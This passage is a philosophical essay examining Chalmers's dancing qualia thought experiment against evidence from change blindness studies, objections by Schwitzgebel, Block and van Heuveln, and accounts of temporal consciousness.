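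In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998), an experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. During each conversation, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. The experimenter swapped places with one of the carriers while the door hid them, and the carrier continued the conversation. Eight of the fifteen pedestrians didn't notice that they were now talking to a different man.

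The pedestrians' experience surely changed, because the two men had different faces, clothes and voices. They were also attending to the man in front of them, at least in the sense that they were talking to him, though many were probably thinking more about the route than his features. But the door blocked their view during the swap. To notice it, they would have had to compare the second man with their memory of the first, whereas in Chalmers's scenario the apple stays in full view while the experience of it changes.

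Flicker experiments also interrupt the view, but they repeat the change many times. The viewer sees two versions of a picture alternate, with a brief blank between them, and may search for a long time before finding the object that keeps changing colour. In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett (2005) asks people who have just found it whether their qualia were changing before they noticed.

If a viewer's qualia change before the viewer notices, then a rational person can study a picture while part of their experience keeps changing colour, and not know it. If the qualia start to change only when the viewer notices, then experience depends on what the subject notices. Dancing qualia would be impossible, but only because no colour experience varies independently of judgment. This would suit Dennett much better than it suits Chalmers, who wants to leave open that experience is something beyond function.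 If viewers don't know when their qualia started to change, they lack the kind of authority over their own experience that makes dancing qualia seem absurd.

Chalmers can still hold that a significant change in experience must be noticeable if he limits the premise to what a person is attending to. In change blindness experiments, viewers find the changing object when their attention reaches it, so the earlier changes were outside their attention. But the premise then covers only a small part of what a person experiences at any moment.

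### Slow changes in plain view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer reported in 2000 that people also miss changes when nothing interrupts the view, if the changes are gradual. These experiments are closer to Chalmers's case because the changing object can be large and right in front of the viewer.

For *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues, including the philosopher Ned Block, showed people a 20-second video of a scene in which a large central area gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. The instructions warned that some features might change, and each video also contained three quick changes that were fairly easy to see. In the experiment that asked people what they had noticed, only 7 of 417 participants clearly described the colour change. Another 7 gave ambiguous answers, and the other 96.6 percent missed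 it. The researchers were not surprised, because fewer than 2 percent of more than a thousand viewers had detected the slow change in similar videos, described in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*.

Frey and colleagues tested what these viewers remembered, but didn't directly ask whether their experience had changed from yellow to orange or stayed yellow. At the end of the video, they covered the image with either a plain grey shape or a busy cartoon that wipes out short-lived visual memory. They then showed a version of the scene and asked whether the coloured area matched what the viewers had seen just before the cover appeared.

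After a grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the initial one, so their most recent impression was apparently no longer yellow. After a cartoon, they accepted both colours about equally often, although they usually rejected a very different colour, such as blue. In a further experiment with 308 new participants, the area stayed the same colour throughout. After a cartoon, people were about as likely to accept a similar colour that had never appeared as the one they had seen. The brain seems to keep a precise record that is too brief to reveal the change and a longer-lasting one that is too coarse.

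This looks like a significant change in experience that nearly everyone missed, though a record in memory isn't the same thing as an experience. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, found evidence that points the other way. They showed people a cartoon living room in which a large couch slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds, then asked for its colour while it was still on the screen. Of 198 participants, 155 said they hadn't noticed any change, and they chose hues close to the couch's original colour. For each degree the couch's hue moved around the colour wheel, their answers moved by only about 0.18 degrees, which was not reliably different from zero. Among the 43 who had noticed, the figure was 0.77.

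Frey and Whitney favour serial dependence as the explanation. This is the visual system's tendency to blend what a person is seeing now with what they saw recently. To test it, they ran a version of the experiment with new participants in which the couch suddenly became a boat of the same hue just as the question appeared. These participants' answers followed the actual hue much more closely, even among those who reported no change, so the bias toward the couch's earlier hue did not carry over to the new object.

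If these answers reflect what people saw, the couch went on looking much the same to most of them while its real colour gradually changed. In that case their experience hardly changed, so the result doesn't count against the noticing premise. But people's answers are only a proxy for their experience. The couch may have looked different from moment to moment, with its earlier colour influencing people only when they had to choose a hue. The two studies don't settle which happened.

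These results are hard to blame on inattention. The participants who watched the couch knew they would be asked about it at an unpredictable moment, and their answers were too precise for people who had stopped looking. Frey and Whitney even suggest that attention makes people more blind to slow changes, because earlier studies found stronger serial dependence for things people attend to.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that each change in these videos is tiny, and only the total is large. A switch flips instantly, and Chalmers himself says that the immediacy matters. This reply seems fair, and it means the premise should be about sudden changes. But it weakens the variant in which ten switches are flipped a second apart. The apple then drifts from red to blue over ten seconds, and the person's failure to notice is not so different from almost everyone's failure to notice the change in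 a slowly changing video.

### Colour at the edge of the visual field

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how much colour people notice away from where they are looking. Their 160 participants wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes as they looked around realistic scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance. On the fifth and last trial, the scene was fully coloured for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the colour faded everywhere except in a circle that followed the person's gaze, and the area outside the circle stayed black and white for the last eight seconds.

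| Radius of the coloured circle | People who missed the change |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees is about as large as a dinner plate at arm's length and takes up less than 5 percent of the visual field. When Cohen and colleagues put the participants back in the scene and told them about the effect, they could all clearly see that the colour was missing and were astonished that they hadn't noticed before.

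Their attention had been elsewhere, so Chalmers can treat this as another case of unattended experience. In a second experiment, 20 people spread their attention widely and looked for the loss of colour. They did much better, but still couldn't reliably detect it beyond about 37.5 degrees from the point of gaze, an area that covers more than two thirds of the visual field in everyday viewing. People can evidently try to attend to a region and still miss a large change there, though one could insist that they weren't really attending to it.

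It is less clear what happened to their experience. Perhaps the edges of the visual field looked colourful before the change and grey afterwards, and people failed to notice the loss. Or perhaps they never experience much colour there and only think they do. The brain may also have filled in the expected colour from memory, so that the scene went on *looking* colourful. The review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* leaves open whether the brain does this all the time or only when the information becomes relevant to what someone is doing.

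In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) examined the role of memory. People who had just seen part of a familiar scene and then turned their heads towards the rest of it noticed missing colour on 33 percent of trials. People who had first seen only a grey image never noticed it. Familiarity thus seems to have helped people detect the loss, which we would not expect if memory simply filled in the missing colour. But each group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

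Eric Schwitzgebel has used the wider disagreement about the richness of experience against Chalmers. Some people say they experience a wide, detailed visual field, background sounds and the pressure of their shoes at any moment. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a real disagreement about what experience is like, and that people's experiences don't vary enough for both sides to be right. If so, many sane and thoughtful people are badly wrong about how much they are experiencing right now. He suggests that thinking about one's feet may create the feeling in them, as opening a refrigerator turns on the light, and so make it seem that the feeling was there all along.

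The headset experiment gives this some support. If the participants' experience lost its colour, they missed a large change. If their experience had hardly any colour to begin with, they had been wrong about an ordinary feature of their own vision. They avoided both mistakes only if the filling-in hypothesis is true.

This objection works better against the fading argument than the dancing argument. Joe believes his experience is richer than it is, and perhaps most people make the same mistake about their own. The person with the switch is wrong about the colour of an apple in the centre of their vision, and neither side of the dispute about richness thinks people are ordinarily wrong about that.

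### Missing a change and being unable to notice it

In all these experiments, the viewers could have noticed the change. They usually see it at once when someone tells them where to look or speeds up the video. The changes reach the parts of the brain that control reports, or would if the viewers attended to them. The person with the switch could not notice the change even if they knew what the switch did, were warned before each flip and were offered a large reward for spotting it. The experiments don't contradict Chalmers's premise that people *can* notice, because none of them produced a large, sudden change in something people were attending to that they could not notice.

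This reply is correct, so the experiments don't refute the premise. Schwitzgebel answers that he doesn't see why changes that nobody can access should be so implausible. The switch is set up to hide the changes that people normally detect, so it is not surprising that nobody notices them.

The experiments may bear more on the feeling that dancing qualia are absurd. Chalmers's argument depends on how hard it is to believe that someone could miss such a change. The people in the headsets were astonished at what they had just failed to notice. If people misjudge what they would notice in a virtual concert hall that badly, it is not obvious why we should trust their judgment about what they would notice with a silicon circuit in their brain.

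Psychologists' explanations of change blindness also support the opponent. A quick change normally produces a sudden jump in the signals from the eye, which attracts attention. A blank screen or a passing door hides the jump, and a slow change never produces one. Without that cue, the viewer has to compare the present scene with a record of the earlier one, and the record may not be good enough. Flipping Chalmers's switch sends no such jump to the rest of the brain and leaves any record there exactly as it would otherwise have been. If people notice changes in either of these ways, we should expect the person to miss the change in experience.

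Chalmers himself argues that the person would fail to notice any change. He finds it incredible that there could be a change in experience for them to miss. So the description of how noticing works can't be what makes the case incredible, and he needs some other reason to think that experience never changes without the person noticing.

### A red tree that looks green

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel sets aside the general unreliability of introspection and asks only what we should expect in Chalmers's special cases. He reuses the introspection module from his and Udell's criticism of the Chip Test. If a silicon circuit produces a different colour experience but sends the module the same output as the neurons did, the module will misidentify the experience.

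He compares this to looking at a tree. Suppose you have good eyesight and are looking at a green tree 50 feet away. Someone replaces it with a red tree and puts a device between you and the tree that turns red light into green light. You will judge that the tree is still green. Nobody would find this mistake baffling, because vision is reliable when the light carries the right information, and the device has changed that information.

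One could object that there is no gap between a person and their own experience, as there is between an eye and a tree, so there is no room for error. An experience just is the way things seem to the subject. Schwitzgebel responds with a second model, in which a person experiences whatever the introspection module itself represents. If the module registers red, the person experiences red. To produce dancing qualia, surgeons would then have to make a silicon copy of the module and switch between the two. If material affects experience, the switch changes what it is like for the module to register red. But the module still registers red, sends the same signals and stores the same memories, so the person has no concept or memory with which to detect the difference.

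Schwitzgebel thinks something similar happens in a small way all the time. You see a shade of maroon, blink, and then see a slightly different maroon. You may fail to notice the change because your colour concepts and colour memory are too coarse. He acknowledges that the difference between red and green is much larger, but he thinks the explanation is basically the same. In both cases, the person has nothing suited to tracking the difference.

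The comparison is imperfect, because someone who misses the change in maroon would see the difference if shown both shades side by side, whereas a person whose switch affected only half of the apple would still not notice a difference between the halves. The second model nevertheless answers the objection about the gap. It allows for unnoticed changes without putting anything between the person and their experience, and it needs only the opponent's assumption that material matters. Schwitzgebel grants that introspection is probably less tidy than either model, but thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that no mixture of the two would explain the error.

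He also asks why anyone who doubts Robot's reports should trust those of the hybrids. One could extend trust from the human being down through the hybrids, or distrust from Robot up through them, and he sees nothing in the set-up that favours either direction.

This is a good objection to the fading argument, but it carries over less well to inverted qualia. People who believe that Robot sees blue where humans see red don't doubt that Robot is conscious. They think it sees as many shades as it says it does, with the same vividness, and differs only in which colours they are. They have no distrust to extend up the line. Against them Schwitzgebel has to rely on his models of introspection, which are enough to make the person's failure unsurprising if there is a change to miss. (He doesn't deny that a silicon isomorph would be conscious. He has argued for a similar conclusion on other grounds,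 namely that it would be a strange coincidence if humans, among all the sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, happened to be made of the right stuff.)

### Patients who deny that they are blind

Some real people are massively wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients who have become blind, usually because of damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see, though they probably have no visual experience at all. If this can happen to a human being, Joe might also believe that his faded colours are bright.

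Chalmers replies that such patients are no longer fully rational. Once someone's mechanisms for forming beliefs are damaged, "anything goes", and they might as well believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation, his beliefs fit together, and he doesn't make up stories as people who deny their blindness do. Chalmers therefore claims only that no rational system with *unimpaired* cognitive mechanisms can be so badly mistaken. He adds that Joe's mechanisms must be unimpaired because Joe is a functional isomorph of a healthy person.

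Block challenges this last step in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). As Mogensen reports, Block thinks it natural to say that Joe does have a functional pathology, because the processes Joe uses to introspect his experience misfire completely, which looks like a malfunction if anything does. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that a system's health depends entirely on its fine-grained functional organization. Block objects that this assumption begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether something important about a mind could depend on more than that organization.

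The charge seems right, but only on one reading of "unimpaired". If Chalmers means that a person's introspection gives correct results, the premise is trivially true but doesn't apply to Joe, whose introspection gives incorrect ones. He could instead mean that the person reasons well, has coherent beliefs and responds sensibly to evidence. Everyone can agree that Joe is unimpaired in this sense, so the premise doesn't beg the question, but it needs evidence that people who reason well also introspect well, even when part of their brain is made of something else.

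There is some evidence that massive error about one's own experience comes with independent signs of impairment. In Anton syndrome, for example, blind patients who believe they can see also confabulate. If every known case were like this, Joe would be the first exception. Block doesn't seem to dispute that such an exception would be new, and Schwitzgebel quotes with approval his observation that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". But there is also no precedent for a brain that is half silicon, and both disagree with Chalmers about how much weight the lack of a precedent for such error deserves.

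Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, considers Anton syndrome together with zombies. A disjunctive theory of introspection treats awareness of an experience and the mere impression of such awareness as different kinds of state, even if the subject can't tell which one they are in. A disjunctivist might say that a patient with Anton syndrome isn't introspecting badly, because they have no visual experience to introspect. Schwitzgebel allows for a similar description of Robot. This description doesn't fit the person with the switch, who has a vivid colour experience at every moment and is attending to it.

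Block's charge also fits that person less well than it fits Joe. Joe's introspection is wrong all the time, so it makes sense to say that something is the matter with it. But before the flip, the person sees red and is right about it. After the flip they are like Bill, who has always seen blue and whom believers in inverted qualia don't regard as ill. Neither circuit impairs anyone who uses it permanently, so any pathology consists only in the person's inability to detect the switch between them. Block could call that a pathology too, but the error would then be about how the person's present experience compares with the one they had a moment ago.

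## A change of experience and an experience of change

If the person with the switch makes a mistake, it is about how the apple looks now compared with a moment ago. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that the thought experiment gives no reason to expect anyone to get this comparison right. They agree with Chalmers that the person reports a steady red, and that it would be very implausible for someone to experience colours dancing before their eyes and report no change. But they deny that anyone in the thought experiment experiences the colours dancing.

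Schwitzgebel grants that the person's experience changes, but argues that we shouldn't be surprised if the person fails to notice this by introspection. Van Heuveln and colleagues don't dispute introspection, and they accept a principle of Chalmers's that they call the Coherence Principle. It says that experience and thought generally fit together, so that someone with the experience of a basketball game has thoughts about a basketball game and not about a boring lecture. This doesn't rule out inverted qualia, because blue fits the thoughts of someone who has always seen apples as blue just as well as red fits ours. Chalmers therefore needs a case in which experience and thought clearly don't fit together, and the switch is supposed to provide one.

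### CarboBob and SiliBob

In their version, Bob has his original visual cortex and a silicon copy of it, with a switch between them. "CarboBob" is the physical system made up of Bob's body, his original visual cortex and the rest of his brain. "SiliBob" is made up of the same body and the rest of the brain, with the silicon cortex in place of the original. The switch determines which system is connected, and so which one speaks through Bob's mouth. When Bob's eyes are on an apple, CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue.

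Van Heuveln and colleagues then ask what they call the Crucial Question, which is whether the newly connected system experiences any change when someone flips the switch. They think Chalmers has to answer yes but gives no reason to. A red experience ends and a blue one begins, but this change of experience doesn't imply an experience of change. Suppose a guard who feels cold takes over from a night guard who feels warm. The guard on duty has gone from feeling warm to feeling cold, but neither guard has felt that change.

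They suspect that Chalmers's wording hides the gap. He writes that "my" experience changes "before my eyes", and elsewhere that red and blue dance before the system's "inner eye". This suggests that the visual cortex sends colours to a viewer elsewhere in the brain, who watches them change. There is no such viewer, since the rest of Bob's brain can't see colours without a visual cortex. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Chalmers can give up the inner eye and say that Bob as a whole sees the colours.

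It is also unclear what "experiences a change" means.

| What "SiliBob experiences a change" could mean | Chalmers | Van Heuveln and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One subject has a red experience and then a blue one | Yes | Chalmers gives no reason to think so |
| Someone has an experience of red giving way to blue | His wording suggests it | No |
| Someone notices that the colour has changed | No | No |

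Chalmers has replied that he needs a single individual whose experiences change, and that this individual obviously can't notice the change. So he doesn't accept that the argument requires experience to change in every sense. This leaves open whether both colour experiences belong to the same subject, and whether missing the change would still be absurd if nobody ever experienced red giving way to blue.

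### One subject or two

Chalmers concedes that the argument fails if each flip replaces one subject with another. Van Heuveln and colleagues describe this possibility as two individuals who each drift in and out of their own phenomenal world. They don't insist that this is what happens, because they think it is equally reasonable to identify an individual by physical makeup, which gives two Bobs, or by functional organization, which gives one. An argument that relies on either standard would beg the question.

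Chalmers answers that his limit of a tenth of the brain already deals with this objection, since replacing a small part of the visual cortex is unlikely to turn someone into a different person. If a tenth seems too much, he is willing to replace 5 percent or less.

This reply seems right about persons. If any change in physical makeup produced a new individual, people would be replaced all the time, since brains constantly exchange molecules with the rest of the body. A more sensible physical standard requires only that most of the brain stay the same, and Bob meets it. If the subject of an experience were instead whatever circuit produces it, the switch would replace the subject of Bob's colour experiences but not the subject of his headache, and Bob would have been several subjects all along.

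However, a smaller circuit may change Bob's experience too little for him to notice. Suppose red and blue are 30 just-noticeable steps apart. A circuit of 5 percent divides the series into 20 stretches, and one or more of them must cover at least 1.5 steps. With a circuit of 2 percent there are 50 stretches, each of which could cover only 0.6 of a step, so Bob might miss every change, and nobody would find that strange. Chalmers can use a circuit that small only if colour depends mainly on a small area.

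Van Heuveln and colleagues present the Crucial Question as neutral because it mentions physical systems and avoids the word "individual". But its phrase "the newly connected system" makes it natural to picture someone who arrives at the moment of the flip. Using different names for the system before and after the flip doesn't establish that there are two individuals. We could call a hybrid car's body with the petrol engine "PetrolCar" and the same body with the electric motor "ElectroCar". Although PetrolCar is always noisy and ElectroCar is always quiet, there is only one car, which gets quieter when it switches to the electric motor.

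Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"*, accepts that organizational invariance may be true but argues that neither thought experiment supports it. By Chalmers's account, Greenberg makes much the same point about dancing qualia: the two circuits give two instantiations of the system, so there is no single inner eye. Greenberg grants that Bob would have a sense of being the same person throughout and would say so, but doesn't think this is enough. Chalmers agrees. The sense of identity would presumably survive the replacement of 75 percent of the brain, he says, though the person would not, and this is exactly why he keeps the circuit small. (Greenberg also objects to the "tepid pink" that Joe is supposed to see, which Chalmers calls inessential, and doubts that silicon could do a neuron's job.)

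Even a single subject's experience can change without the subject experiencing the change, though. Suppose the same guard works all night, feels warm, falls into a dreamless sleep and wakes up cold. There is only one guard now, but the guard still hasn't felt the temperature drop. Chalmers's reply therefore answers the suggestion that there are two people but does not address the distinction between a change of experience and an experience of change.

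### Remembering red with a silicon circuit

Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that the answer to the Crucial Question is no. They point out that a reader can reject this claim and still accept that Chalmers's argument has a gap.

They start by assuming that Bob can experience a change only by recalling what he saw before. Chalmers thinks that experiences accompany physical states and are not themselves physical, so a brain can't store them. SiliBob therefore can't retrieve CarboBob's red from memory and compare it with his own blue. His brain can store only physical traces, and it has to produce a new experience from these traces when he remembers something.

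According to van Heuveln and colleagues, the brain remembers what it has seen by reactivating some of the mechanisms involved in seeing. They say that psychological evidence supports this, though they cite none. If the visual cortex is among those mechanisms, SiliBob has to use silicon to remember the apple, so he remembers it as blue. He also sees it as blue, so he notices no change. After another flip, CarboBob sees red and remembers red.

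It is as if Bob could remember a tune only by playing it on the piano in front of him. If someone swaps the piano for one tuned a semitone lower, the tune he remembers and the tune he plays now both come out a semitone lower, so he can't detect the change by comparing them.

The argument depends on where the brain produces remembered colours. Van Heuveln and colleagues say in a note that the relevant mechanisms must be in the cortex that the switch replaces, because CarboBob and SiliBob couldn't otherwise have different visual experiences. But this shows only that the mechanisms for *seeing* colours are there. Bob might remember colours with some other part of his brain, which is made of neurons whichever way the switch is set.

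| Where Bob produces remembered colours | SiliBob sees | SiliBob remembers | What SiliBob misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the replaced circuit | Blue | Blue | That the apple looked red a moment ago |
| Elsewhere in the brain | Blue | Red | That the colour he sees differs from the colour he remembers |

If colour memory lies elsewhere, SiliBob has both colours in mind at once and still judges them to be the same. This is close to the mistake that Twin Fred makes about the two halves of his visual field, and it is much harder to explain away. It would also affect Bill, who has had the silicon circuit for years. Whenever he looked away from an apple and pictured it, he would picture it red, and whenever he looked back, he would see it as blue. He would never notice the difference. People who believe in inverted qualia usually think instead that someone like Bill has blue wherever others have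 red, in memory as well as in sight.

So an opponent of Chalmers has good reason to hope that seeing and remembering share a circuit, and whether they do is an empirical question. If Bob's brain contains a circuit that he uses for seeing but not for remembering, Chalmers could choose that one, and the reply from memory would fail.

Even if the two do share a circuit, SiliBob's memory is wrong. Assuming Bob is one person, he saw red a second ago and now remembers it as blue. Van Heuveln and colleagues explain this mistake but don't remove it. Their explanation still matters, because a mistake about how something looked a second ago is easier to accept than a mistake about how it looks now. Nothing in Bob's present experience could reveal the mistake to him. The mistake also doesn't show that his memory stored anything badly, since the trace is exactly the one that would have let him remember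 red if nobody had touched the switch.

### Replacing the whole brain

Van Heuveln and colleagues also change the thought experiment so that the reader can't imagine a viewer in the rest of the brain. Each flip now instantly creates a copy of Bob's whole brain in the other material and destroys the old brain. If the new brain is silicon, SiliBob sees blue where CarboBob saw red a moment earlier. They think it is now obvious that he doesn't experience a change, because his experiences would have been the same if the silicon brain had come into existence without any carbon brain before it. In that case he wouldn't say "Wow, I just became conscious!" either. Readers who still doubt this can imagine replacing the whole body too.

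Chalmers can object that this changes the size of the replaced part, the one feature he was careful about. Van Heuveln and colleagues answer that the two cases are alike in every way that matters, since replacing the whole brain changes Bob's visual experience if and only if replacing the cortex alone does. That may be true, but it concerns which colours Bob's brain produces and doesn't show that the same subject survives in both cases.

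*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) disputes a related and common intuition that someone could survive the gradual replacement of their brain by artificial parts, but not a procedure that scans the brain, builds a copy and destroys the original. If the intuition is wrong because people would survive both procedures, Chalmers could switch the whole brain at once instead of a small circuit, and his argument would then work against every inversion large enough to notice. If people would survive neither, Bob might still survive a single small replacement, but a series of them would end with someone else.

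The claim that SiliBob's predecessor is irrelevant has a further problem. Suppose someone has just watched a traffic light turn from red to green, and at that moment a machine replaces the person with a perfect copy made of ordinary neurons. The copy never saw the red light, but it will seem to the copy that the light has just changed, because its brain contains the right traces. The copy has this impression even though, like SiliBob, it might as well have come into existence with no predecessor.

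SiliBob therefore lacks that impression because his brain contains no trace of a *difference* between the earlier colour and the present one, not because the earlier brain is irrelevant. Chalmers agrees that the trace is missing. The whole-brain case helps to dispel the idea of an inner eye, but it adds little to what both sides already accept.

### The state just after the flip

Van Heuveln and colleagues combine these ideas into a more exact argument:

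1. Any experience that SiliBob has, including an experience of change, depends on a physical state of SiliBob.
2. Just after the flip, SiliBob is in the same physical state as he would be in if he had always been connected.
3. If he had always been connected, he would not be experiencing a change.

So SiliBob does not experience a change.

The comparison with Bill has already supported the claim that the person with the switch doesn't *judge* that the colour has changed. Here it is supposed to rule out an *experience* of change too. This result would be stronger, and it doesn't depend on where the brain stores memories. If memory and sight don't match in SiliBob, they don't match in Bill either, so the flip didn't cause the mismatch.

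The argument needs experience at a moment to depend only on the physical state *at that moment*, which is more than the first premise states. Chalmers's view that laws of nature connect experience with the physical doesn't imply this, because the laws could connect an experience with a process that takes time. Some brain properties, such as a neuron's firing 40 times a second, exist only over a period of time.

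Let $w$ be the length of time over which brain activity has to extend to produce an experience. An experience at time $t$ then depends on what the brain did between $t - w$ and $t$. If someone flips the switch at time 0, SiliBob and Bill have the same relevant activity once $t \geq w$, because only silicon has been active in the circuit throughout. But for

$$0 < t < w,$$

the relevant stretch includes some activity in Bob's neurons and some in his chips, whereas Bill's includes only activity in chips. During this short period the second premise is false, and the comparison with Bill doesn't tell us what Bob experiences.

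The activity in question took place in Bob's own head a fraction of a second ago, so letting experience depend on it is different from letting experience depend on whether someone was born in the Southern Hemisphere, which Chalmers rightly finds implausible. But the period matters only if an experience of change can take place within it, and that depends on how people experience change.

### A flip within the specious present

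When you watch a friend wave, you seem to see the arm moving, rather than seeing it in different positions and working out that it must have moved. Many philosophers conclude that experience directly covers a short interval, which William James called the specious present. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, reports estimates of 2 to 3 seconds for the longest interval that people can experience as a whole. Some researchers also propose a "functional moment" of about 30 to 60 milliseconds, within which people don't experience one part as earlier than another.

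If there is a specious present, van Heuveln and colleagues are wrong to assume that Bob can experience a change only by recalling the past. Suppose his specious present lasts one second and someone flips the switch halfway through. His circuit produces half a second of red followed by half a second of blue. The question is whether he experiences red giving way to blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) entry gives a reason not to answer too quickly. Philosophers who think that we directly experience change usually distinguish an experience of succession from a succession of experiences. Someone who hears tone C and then tone D in two entirely separate episodes doesn't experience C being followed by D. Van Heuveln and colleagues draw the same distinction, which is accepted in a field that has nothing to do with silicon. But the main accounts of how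 people experience time differ on how it applies to Bob.

| Account | What it takes experience to be | Does Bob experience red giving way to blue? |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | A series of still snapshots | No |
| Retentional | Momentary states that also present the recent past | Probably not |
| Extensional | Episodes that themselves last for a while | Yes, if red and blue belong to one episode |

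On the cinematic account, Bob has snapshots of red and then snapshots of blue. No snapshot contains a change, and people become aware of changes only through memory. Bob is in the same position as someone watching an ordinary light turn blue, except that Bob's memory contains no record of the difference. This account suits van Heuveln and colleagues best, because it makes recall necessary after all.

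On the retentional account, each momentary experience includes an awareness of what has just happened, called a retention. A retention has to present the recent past *as* past. Hoerl explains that if someone listening to two successive tones simply went on hearing the first along with the second, they would hear a chord. Just after the flip, Bob sees the apple as blue. If his retention presents red, he experiences red giving way to blue, but if it presents blue, he experiences a steady blue.

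Bill helps here. On this account a momentary state is enough for an experience of change, and apart from the idle neural circuit, Bob's momentary state soon after the flip is just like Bill's. If Bob's retention presents red, Bill's does too. Bill would then see the apple as turning from red to blue at every moment, without its ever having been red. It is much more natural to suppose that Bill sees a steady blue, and so does Bob. Before the flip, every moment of Bob's experience presents a steady red, and after it every moment presents a steady blue. At no moment does the apple seem to him to be changing colour. (If a retention itself takes a few milliseconds of brain activity to produce, there may be an equally short exception.)

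The retentional account removes much of what makes dancing qualia seem absurd. It implies that nobody watches an apple turn blue and fails to register it, which is what readers naturally imagine when Chalmers writes that the colours dance before his eyes. Bob's experience still changes, and if he is one person he is still wrong about how the apple looked a second ago, which may also be hard to believe.

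Extensionalists think that an experience of change unfolds along with the change, so it doesn't have to exist at a single moment. The experience of a light turning from red to green, for example, has earlier and later parts. If this is right, half a second of red and half a second of blue could together be Bob's experience of red giving way to blue, without any recall or retention. Bill has no such experience, because he experiences blue for the whole second. After the flip, his state at each moment is the same as Bob's, but on this view Bob's experience of change spans the whole second.

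On this account, the exact argument fails, and the answer to the Crucial Question may be yes. This would be a problem for van Heuveln and colleagues, who have agreed that it would be very implausible for someone to experience a change of this kind and report nothing, which is what Bob does.

They could answer that red and blue don't form a single episode. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, extensionalists explain how people experience time by the relations between the briefer parts of an experience. Someone who thinks that material matters to colour could also think that it matters to these relations. In that case the change from neurons to silicon would split Bob's experience into two separate episodes, like those of the person who hears C and then D without hearing one follow the other.

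This is possible, but it has odd consequences. The switch affects only one circuit. If Bob hears a steady hum while he looks at the apple, neurons produce his experience of the hum both before and after the flip, so that experience should continue without a break. He would experience the first stretch of hum together with red and the second together with blue, and he would hear the two stretches as one continuous sound, yet his experiences of red and blue would not be joined in this way. This is not contradictory, but it means that a stream of consciousness could break in one place and stay continuous everywhere else, without affecting what the subject says.

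Quick flips strengthen the point. If someone flips the switch once a second and Bob's specious present lasts 2 seconds, no specious present contains only one colour. An opponent who denies that Bob experiences change would have to say that his colour experience is always fragmented, although he says that he sees an apple of a steady colour.

Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne have argued that some questions about such short intervals have no answer. In their examples, as Hoerl describes them, a person reports seeing one moving dot after two still dots have flashed in different places. One can say that the person saw two still dots and immediately misremembered them, or that the brain combined the dots before the person saw anything. They think there is no real difference between these descriptions at such timescales. If they are right, there may also be no difference between a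 Bob who experiences red giving way to blue and immediately loses track of it, and a Bob who never experiences the change. But other researchers treat the question about the dots as open. Even if it has no answer, that reasoning would not apply to flips that are minutes apart.

### Two colours at the same time

Chalmers's case against the objection depends partly on a disputed account of time, so he would do better with an example that does not depend on time. Hawthorne's Twin Fred has already suggested one, the apple that looks half red and half blue to someone who judges it to be red all over. The colour circuits on each side of the brain serve the opposite half of the visual field, so Bob would always be in this position if surgeons permanently replaced the circuits on one side with silicon.

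No system takes over from another here, so the comparison with the two guards doesn't apply to Bob. An opponent could suggest that there are now two subjects side by side, each with half a visual field. But the connections between the two sides of the brain still carry the same signals as before, so it's hard to see what would have divided him.

One could draw the same distinction again and say that Bob has a difference of experience without an experience of difference. That may be right for differences too small to notice, but it is hard to say what the distinction would mean when red and blue are next to each other in one visual field.

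This version requires the colour of each half to depend on the material of the circuits for that half, and someone who ties colour to the material of the whole brain can deny this. It also won't persuade anyone who, like Schwitzgebel, expects introspection to miss whatever makes no difference to the brain's signals. But van Heuveln and colleagues accept that experience and thought normally fit together. They object only to the step from a change of experience to an experience of change, which Chalmers doesn't need here.

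## Could our experiences be changing unnoticed now?

Nobody has installed a switch like Bob's, but Chalmers argues that if dancing qualia are possible at all, they might be "happening to us all the time". His reasoning has five steps:

1. Suppose that experience depends on material detail as well as on functional organization, as his opponents believe.
2. In a living brain, material detail changes constantly. Molecules move about, and new atoms take the place of old ones.
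3. Natural selection keeps function fairly steady, because survival depends on it. A property that makes no difference to function makes none to survival, so selection does nothing to keep it steady.
4. Our experiences may therefore be changing significantly from moment to moment, while we go on saying and doing exactly what we would have said and done anyway.
5. We normally dismiss this thought because we believe that we would notice. Anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that belief and can't use it here.

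Chalmers doesn't think our experiences are changing without our noticing. If function determines experience, molecular changes that don't affect function can't affect experience either. He presents the possibility of such unnoticed changes as a further problem with rejecting organizational invariance.

### How fast the material changes

The second step is true. Neurons continually break down their proteins and build new ones. The study *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* estimates that neurons replace about 0.7 percent of the protein at their synapses, the connections between neurons, every hour. Nearly all of the 191 synaptic proteins that the researchers identified had a half-life of two to five days. At a constant rate of 0.7 percent an hour, the share of the original protein left after $t$ hours is

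$$e^{-0.007t}.$$

Half of it is gone after about four days, and less than 1 percent is left after a month. A tenth of it, the same share of the brain that Chalmers's switch replaces, is gone in about 15 hours.

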